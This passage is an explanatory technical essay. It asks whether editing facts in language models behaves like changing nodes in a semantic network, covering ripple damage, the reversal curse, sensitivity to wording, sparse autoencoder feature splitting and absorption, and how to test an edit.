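Even in a real word network, fading does not mean that most of the disturbance stays near the edit. Suppose each link passes on half of the activation and each node leads to three new ones, which is about the branching Quillian expected in a full memory. A node $d$ links away then receives $(1/2)^d$ of the original activation, but there are $3^d$ such nodes, so together they receive

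$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^d$$

Four links from the edit, each node receives about 6% of the original amount, but the 81 nodes at that distance together receive five times the original amount. A developer who tested only the edit's immediate neighbours would miss most of the effect.

Damage in edited models doesn't fade steadily with distance from the edited fact. In the FACTPROP experiments, it fell after the first hop and then hardly fell further. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edits did the most damage to facts with no connection to the edited ones in the knowledge graph.

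The comparison fails partly because a neural network has no links along which an edit could spread from concept to concept. *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* contrasts semantic networks with vector models. In a semantic network, "snake" may link directly to "lizard" but reach "elephant" only through other nodes. In a vector model, any two concepts have a distance, whether or not anything connects them. A ROME edit changes the edited layer's output for closely and distantly related facts in the same step.

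Fading with distance is also the wrong standard for the changes an edit implies, because many of them remain just as certain, though others may become less so. For example, if an edit moves Rome to France, the Colosseum and everything inside it must be in France too.

### Do the effects run both ways?

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They invented facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could already know them. For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. Each order of a fact came in 30 paraphrases. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these sentences, they asked about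 the first 60 facts from both ends:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Strict scoring alone doesn't explain the zeros, because after name-first training, the model prompted with a description gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and other training settings did not help. Yet models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

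Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the representation of A so that it helps to predict B, but nothing in that training step depends on predicting A from B. In terms of keys and values, the step stores B under a key for A, while the reverse question supplies a key for B. The model can fail on the reverse question even though gradient overlap is symmetric, because the symmetry implies only that training in either order helps the other by about the same amount, which can be zero.

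The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training text. They also asked the reverse question only about parents GPT-4 had already named, which makes a gap likely. But Llama models without chat training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

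#### Edits asked from the other end

Edits to weights have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) made edits such as changing the country whose capital is Paris from France to England, then asked for the capital of England, which should now be Paris. Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer 98.45% of the time when asked in the direction of the edit, but 0.88% of the time when asked in reverse. With most methods, the edit did not make the desired reverse answer more probable. An editing method that puts the new fact in the prompt reached 51.78% in reverse.

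ROME edits to GPT-2 fail in the same way when the model writes freely. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model describes the tower as being in Rome if the prompt names it. If the prompt is about Rome and doesn't name the tower, the model writes about the Colosseum instead. If the prompt is about Paris, the model still places the tower in Paris.

Some apparent reversal failures are correct answers. Kafka wrote *The Trial*, but a model that completes "Kafka has written" with *The Castle* is also right. Xu and colleagues therefore used only yes-or-no questions for relations like this one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse.

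#### Training that works in both directions

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on such tasks by also training models on text in reverse order, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact.

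A model that can answer in both directions may still store two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to restore hidden parts of sentences. Most facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared only as "A > B", where the symbol stands for a relation. Ordinary next-word training gave almost no correct reversals. Training with hidden words did much better, unless the researchers never hid A:

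| Test facts | BERT-style model | Next-word model with hidden words | Either model, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial entities and relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models learned to answer with A only if training had sometimes required them to predict it. The activations for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart, and a linear classifier had trouble telling whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though the results don't rule out a nonlinear connection.

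Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Even in these models, an edit had to cover both directions of a fact to work well in both. Editing methods carried over from ordinary language models left the answers to reverse questions unchanged. The researchers' own method, which turns one statement into two edits, one for each direction, raised accuracy on Xu and colleagues' reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another.

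### Does the wording matter?

In Quillian's memory, every use of a meaning points to the same type node, so the phrasing of a question shouldn't matter. Edited language models partly meet this standard. In RippleEdits, a new fact about Prince usually held when the question used his full name. But edits often fail to carry over to another language, and they wrongly carry over to negated sentences.

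Edits can spread irregularly among related words. After a ROME edit to what cheese comes from, GPT-2's answer for "fromage" stayed the same, while its answers for some individual cheeses changed. Editing "cheddar" changed the probabilities for "cheese" more than those for "cheddar". In a word network, a change to "cheese" should pass down to "cheddar", but not the other way around. These results varied considerably with the prompt and the edit, so the exact pattern may not mean much.

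Guo and colleagues found a cause of this sensitivity in diffusion models. The first layer's attention copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position before the next layers retrieve the fact. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the relation's words, the layer kept 84% of its effect. "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is the political center of" therefore lead to different keys, even though the same fact completes both. To cover more wordings, their method hides parts of the original sentence in various ways and searches for one new value that works for all the versions.

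A model can also have something like a shared node that an edit misses. For example, Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages, but an edit tied to the English name in an early layer may take effect before the model has formed that kind of shared representation.

### Are there separate nodes to edit?

If a model had one node per concept, a developer could find the node and change it. The main tool for finding such nodes is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features. But the features it finds depend on how many it is built to hold.

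#### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger autoencoder trained on the same model had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues later saw one San Francisco feature in Claude become two in a larger autoencoder and eleven in the largest.

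None of these autoencoders is the correct one for finding *the* San Francisco node. Suppressing one of the eleven features may leave most of the concept in place, and suppressing the single broad feature may affect more than the developer intended.

#### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a feature that looks general fails to respond to some of the cases it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024, using features that detect a word's first letter. A feature may respond to almost every word that begins with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" encodes the first letter instead.

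This happens because autoencoder training rewards using few features at a time. Let $s$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $w$ the direction for everything else about "short". The autoencoder could represent the word with two active features, $s$ and $w$. But "short" always begins with S, so a single feature with the direction

$$s + w$$

gives the same result with only one active feature. Removing the general S feature then leaves the first letter of "short" untouched, and removing the "short" feature removes some information about its first letter too.

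The same could happen with a dangerous concept. A feature that seems to cover all bioweapons might not activate for one pathogen that has its own feature, and a developer who suppressed the general feature would miss that pathogen.

Because of splitting and absorption, an autoencoder's list of features is not a reliable list of the model's nodes. The model may still have separate nodes, since both problems may be faults of the autoencoder rather than of the model.

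#### Concepts on a circle

Some concepts lie on a shared shape instead of each having its own direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and that Llama 3 represents months the same way. Changing a day's position on the circle in Mistral also changed the model's answers to questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?"

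Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. A developer tries to erase Monday by removing its direction, which sets the first coordinate of every day to zero:

| Day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | (0, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | (0, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, 0.43) |

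The distance between Tuesday and Wednesday falls from 0.87 to 0.19, so later layers may confuse them. Wednesday was affected because the developer removed one of the two dimensions it shares with Monday, not because a link between Monday and Wednesday carried a disturbance.

### What the picture gets right

Related concepts often lie close together in a model, and this closeness can resemble human associations. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms* describes networks built from the words that language models name when asked for associations. Simulated spreading activation in these networks roughly matches human priming data. However, such a network summarizes a model's answers, so it may match human data even if the model stores nothing as nodes and links.

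Hierarchies also leave traces inside models. Park and colleagues (2024) estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, in Gemma and Llama 3 models. Their theory predicts that the difference between a concept and a broader one is at right angles to the broader one. If $a$ is the vector for "animal" and $b$ the vector for "bird", then

$$a \cdot (b - a) = 0$$

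For example, let the vector for "animal" be $a = (2, 0)$, the vector for "bird" be $b = (2, 1)$ and the vector for "mammal" be $(2, -1)$. Moving from "bird" to "mammal" changes only the second coordinate, so the result is still an animal. Removing the first coordinate affects all three concepts. We would expect the same from a word network with links from "bird" and "mammal" to "animal".

Their measurements mostly fit the prediction. But right angles are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and some ways of estimating vectors make them more likely, so this is only moderate evidence that models organize concepts by kind. These measurements also don't show that an edit will follow the hierarchy. For example, erasing "vehicle" from an image generator left it able to draw cars.

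Well-connected entities also matter more, as they would in a word network. Zhang and colleagues found in the FACTPROP experiments that popular facts were more fragile even when the edited fact had a rare answer. Editing facts about highly connected entities also changed the model's attention more when it processed neighbouring facts. A developer can use a graph to find such entities before making an edit.

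### Using a word network to test an edit

A word network is useful for listing what ought to change after an edit, because its links record which facts depend on which. After editing Messi's team, a developer can follow the links to his league and probable country of residence. The developer can also test the link in reverse by asking whether Inter Miami's squad includes Messi, which is a yes-or-no question because the club has many players. In further tests, the developer can describe Messi without naming him or ask the question in Spanish. The network provides the right answers whether or not the model contains anything like it.

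The same graph is a poor guide to collateral damage, because its links describe relations between facts in the world, while damage depends on the weights and directions the facts share. The goalkeeper in Norway may be two links from Messi in a graph that includes the concept "footballer" and many links away in one that leaves it out, but neither distance measures how much his key overlaps with Messi's. To find damage, the developer should test facts whose activations resemble the edited one's, plus a random sample of distant facts in case the edit has shifted everything.
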